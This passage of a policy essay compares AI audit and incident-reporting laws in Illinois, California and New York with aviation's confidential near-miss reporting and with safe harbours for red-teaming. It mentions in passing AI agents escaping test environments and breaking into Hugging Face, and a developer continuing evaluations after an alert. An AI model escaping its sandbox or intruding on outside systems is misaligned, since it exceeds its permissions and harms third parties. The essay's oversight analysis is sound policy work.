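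The Act does not let the auditor choose a test. It gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary", which plainly includes unredacted documents, probably includes logs, and less clearly includes the model. An auditor could argue that checking a score requires running the test again, and the developer could reply that the logs are enough. The developer may also ban note-taking and make auditors read everything on its premises.

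The auditor's report has to cover:

- whether the developer substantially complied, and any material deviations, with the reasons for them
- its internal controls, including whether it gave senior staff the power to enforce the framework
- the audit's methods, the people who worked on it and their conflicts of interest.

Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security or public safety, but it generally has to describe what it removed and why. The state also gets the redacted copy, and the developer can keep the permitted redactions in place even if the Attorney General asks to see the report. Unless there is a lawsuit or an investigation, the auditor may therefore be the only outsider who ever reads the full report.

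The audit also covers only one section of the Act, and the duty to report critical safety incidents is in another. An auditor would look at how the company handles incidents, because the framework must describe that, but wouldn't have to confirm that the company filed every required report. Any federal scheme that Illinois accepts as a substitute, however, must include audits of incident reporting.

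The Act changes who looks for faults, but a fault that is found still costs the developer as much as before. A company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one, and a published audit would give the Attorney General a starting point for an investigation. The audit therefore gives companies a reason to follow their frameworks, but it also adds to the incentive, already present under SB 53, to write vague ones.

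The public can't easily tell which companies SB 53 covers. A smaller provision in Illinois fixes this problem. From January 2027, large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with the state, which will publish a list of those that have.

### California: verifiers that nobody has to hire

Governor Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors on 9 September 2026. Neither requires a developer to have an audit.

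SB 813 comes closest to letting an outsider choose the tests. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state will designate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing the risks of AI models. Each applicant proposes the benchmarks, metrics and methods it would use, and the Government Operations Agency decides whether it qualifies, under criteria due by January 2028. A developer that hires a verifier would have its model assessed by methods it didn't write, but it could still choose the verifier whose tests it expected to pass.

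An earlier version of the bill would have made such shopping harder. A California Assembly analysis describes a state commission that would have published its own minimum and advanced standards for assessing models. Legislators dropped the commission, and under the final law the agency instead consults working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, called the law a "first-in-the-nation framework" for outside assessments, but developers have little reason to use it. The main legal benefit is that, in a lawsuit over harm done by a model, an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A bad audit might also be relevant, and could help the person suing. A company that fears this may prefer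 no audit, as in the economists' models of compulsory disclosure.

An early draft apparently offered developers more. *California Senate Bill SB813*, a summary on the bill-tracking site LegiPlex, describes a legal presumption that might have protected the developers of certified models. That protection would have attracted more companies, but it would also have made a lenient verifier extremely valuable to them.

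The other law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of the controls a company needs to comply with California law, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The audit report goes to the audited company, and nobody has to publish it. The law's most useful requirement is that auditors list the limits of their work, including anything within the scope that they didn't assess and any material gaps in their evidence or access. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach listed their limits voluntarily, and without that list readers would not have known how much OpenAI had kept out of scope.

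### New York: a faster report and no audit

Earlier drafts of New York's RAISE Act included outside audits and whistleblower protection, but the final law has neither, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The governor signed the act in December 2025 and negotiated amendments to it on 27 March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amendments replaced the entire original article (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

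A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so. Illinois also allows 72 hours from reasonable belief, while California allows 15 days from discovery. The reasonable-belief standard may matter more than the number of hours. At OpenAI, staff saw warning signs weeks before the leaders responsible understood them. The standard would make it harder for a company in that position to argue that the 72 hours hadn't started because no executive had reached a conclusion.

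New York's definition of a critical safety incident follows California's closely, and Illinois copied it almost word for word. Under either law, OpenAI would have had the same argument for not reporting the Hugging Face breach.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer have an audit? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No | No | No |
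| Who chooses the tests? | The developer, in its framework | The verifier proposes methods when it applies to the state | Nobody; the auditor checks controls | The developer |
| Who pays the auditor? | The developer | The developer may | Usually the client | No auditor |
| What must come out? | A summary and a redacted report | The verifier's methods, in a yearly report to legislators; no results | The auditor's registration details | The developer's own publications |

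### Auditors who depend on their clients

All three auditor laws allow the developer to pay the auditor. Illinois and California both ban fees that depend on the audit's result, and Illinois also bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. But neither rule stops a developer from replacing a strict auditor the following year.

In a hypothetical example, an auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the work for five more years. If a harsh report has a 50% chance of losing the client, it costs the auditor an average of 0.5 × 5 × $2 million, or $5 million. The auditor would write the report only if it valued its reputation at more than that. The pressure to soften reports is probably stronger in frontier AI, because there are only a handful of clients.

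The best evidence on this problem comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested another arrangement on a randomly chosen group of these factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and sent other people to recheck some readings. Auditors in this group were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less.

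The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. A pollution reading is also easier to recheck than a judgement about whether a company "substantially complied" with a safety framework. Still, the experiment measured an effect on both the reports and the companies' behaviour, and few AI testing laws are supported by comparable evidence.

None of the three states assigns auditors to developers or pays auditors from a pooled fund. Illinois could do both with little new administration, because it already charges each large developer a share of the cost of running the Act. It could collect audit fees the same way and choose each developer's auditor itself.

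California weakened one of its conflict-of-interest rules for auditors as AB 1405 moved through the legislature. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law bars the individuals working on an audit from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit, so they can start negotiating the day after it ends. People who worked on the audited subject at the company must still wait 12 months before they can take part in the audit.

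There is also a shortage of people who can do this work. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues concluded in November that California would need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". Until it does, strict independence rules may disqualify many of the people who understand the models best, because they have worked for the labs.

### The promises of September 2026

Companies also made voluntary promises about outside scrutiny that month. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", proposing to put outside evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, according to the news agency ANI. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated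 Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

No court can enforce the accord, which Trump described as "morally binding". A developer that ignores it risks only bad publicity and the president's displeasure, whereas skipping the Illinois audit can bring a penalty. But the accord also covers Nvidia, which mainly sells chips and may not be subject to the Illinois audit, which covers only large developers of frontier models.

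Embedded evaluators could learn of a company's testing decisions in time to object, which yearly auditors can't. They may hear about a test that the company considered and dropped, or see an alert on the day it goes off. In late June, for example, OpenAI staff allowed an evaluation to continue after an alert, and an embedded evaluator might have objected. An auditor arriving the next spring would find at most a record of the decision.

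Embedded evaluators will face the limits that OpenAI set for the Hugging Face investigators if the company decides what they can see and publish. They may also grow close to the staff they work with. For its promise to be useful, the company would need to state who pays the evaluators, whether they can run their own tests, and whether they can tell the public if it asks them to leave.

### How pilots report their own mistakes

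On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ridge. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached pilots at TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by inviting pilots, controllers and others to report such events. Few people want to confess to the agency that can suspend their licence, so in 1976 NASA, which doesn't license or punish pilots, took over handling the reports. NASA still runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), and the FAA pays for most of it.

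A report goes through several steps:

1. The person fills in a form, with their name and contact details on a detachable strip.
2. NASA's analysts, who include experienced pilots and controllers, read it. They may phone the person to ask for more detail.
3. If the report describes a hazard that somebody should fix quickly, NASA sends an alert to the FAA or whoever else can act.
4. NASA returns the strip to the person, stamped with the date, and keeps no record of who they were.
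5. The analysts remove other details that could identify someone, such as the airline and the exact date, and add many of the reports to a public database.

The stamped strip is the pilot's proof of having reported. Federal regulations bar the FAA from using an ASRS report to punish anyone, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record that the pilot broke the rules. But it waives the fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent, involved no crime or accident, and didn't reveal a lack of competence, if the FAA hasn't found the pilot in violation in the previous five years, and if the pilot reported within ten days.

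So the immunity is narrow. A pilot who deliberately flies too low gets no waiver. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached. The waiver also applies only to the FAA's penalties, so it doesn't stop an injured passenger from suing.

The system has received more than two million reports since 1976, and about 100,000 a year recently. NASA warns against using these reports to calculate rates, because reporting is voluntary and nobody knows what share of events goes unreported. If the database holds 100 reports of planes at the wrong altitude, probably at least about that many cases occurred, but the real number could be 200 or 20,000. A rise in reports might mean that flying became more dangerous, or that more pilots had heard about the waiver. The waiver probably also skews which events get reported, since pilots have the most reason to file after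 breaking a rule when somebody may have noticed.

California's disengagement reports gave the public a count with very little explanation, roughly the opposite of ASRS, which provides detailed explanations but no usable count. Explanations are far more useful for finding out that an instruction is confusing pilots.

### Confidential reports of near misses

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar system for AI, with compulsory disclosure of severe incidents and a voluntary, anonymised database for the rest. The federal standards body NIST would run the database, which would be modelled on ASRS. Many contributors work for insurers, which would like the data so they can set prices. The paper cites a medical precedent, the Closed Claims Project, which pooled malpractice claims and used them to develop safer practices. It credits the project with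 helping to sharply reduce deaths.

Such a database could fill an obvious gap by collecting reports of near misses. The first escape by OpenAI's agents, in May 2026, hurt nobody and almost certainly fell outside SB 53's reporting requirements. If OpenAI had filed a confidential report and NIST had passed the warning on, Anthropic might have checked its own test environments in June instead of late July.

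Reporters would be harder to keep anonymous in an AI version of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Aviation has hundreds of thousands of pilots, so removing the pilot's name and airline from a report usually hides who wrote it. Trout and colleagues note that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments. A report about "a leading developer" could therefore refer to only a few companies, and the technical details might reveal which one.

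The penalties also differ. The FAA can promise not to take a pilot's licence, but an engineer at an AI company mostly fears being fired, which no agency can waive. Illinois protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, but only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who reports that an agent escaped and read a few web pages might not qualify. A near-miss system would need to protect any honest report of a safety problem.

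The main objection to confidential reporting is that it keeps the public uninformed. This objection has some force, because a company could report an alarming failure to officials while assuring its customers that all was well. ASRS partly avoids the problem by publishing what happened and concealing only who was involved. An AI database could do the same, perhaps after a delay for security fixes. Confidentiality should also end when someone outside the company has been harmed. Hugging Face and its users, for example, needed to know whose agents had broken in.

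### Safe harbours for honest testing

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who meet certain conditions. For outside researchers, the threat of punishment often comes from the developer. Someone who tries to make a chatbot produce dangerous instructions may be breaking its terms of use, and could lose their account or be sued. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked developers to promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test in good faith and report their findings responsibly. This would help people test models without the developer hiring them, choosing their tests or setting their fee.

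Critics worry that attackers would pose as researchers. A developer could reduce that risk by asking researchers to register first. But it shouldn't be the only judge of who qualifies, because it could turn away the researchers who criticize it most.

Lawmakers could offer developers a safe harbour as well. Suppose a company finds a reportable fault. If it reports the fault it pays $1 million, and if it hides the fault it pays $3 million when somebody finds out. Hiding is cheaper whenever the chance of being caught is below one in three. If the state waives the fine for prompt reports, the company no longer saves money by hiding the fault, or by not looking for it. (The figures are invented, and in practice bad publicity would remain.)

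SB 53 already contains a limited safe harbour, which Illinois copied. It exempts developers from reporting deception that they deliberately provoke in a test, so it removes the report along with the penalty. A safe harbour modelled on aviation's would remove only the penalty and keep the report, which would give officials more to learn from.

The FAA's conditions on immunity offer a way to stop a careless company from running its tests badly and avoiding every fine by reporting itself. Under those conditions, OpenAI might have avoided a fine for the first escape in the Hugging Face case, in May, if it had reported it within ten days. It would be much less likely to avoid one for the July attack, because it had restarted the evaluations despite knowing the danger, and an outside organisation had suffered a break-in. A company also runs far more tests than a pilot makes flights, so a regulator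 would probably want to ask whether the same fault had happened before instead of applying the five-year rule unchanged.

### Testing in place of reporting

Bommasani and colleagues suggest waiving some reports for developers that test enough before release. This would reverse the usual incentive, because under most of the rules described so far, more testing only gives developers more to report.

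If the developer decides how much testing is enough, it can run a light test and claim the exemption. The regulator could instead set the number of attempts, the tools and the testing time, and have the developer register them before seeing any results. An outside auditor could then confirm that the tests took place, a kind of check Illinois's auditors will already be making.

The exemption would be safer if it covered routine paperwork, such as the quarterly summaries of internal risk, but not incident reports. Incidents after release provide different information from tests before it, and reports of them are most valuable when they reveal something the tests missed. Officials therefore most need to hear from a developer that tested thoroughly and still had a serious failure.
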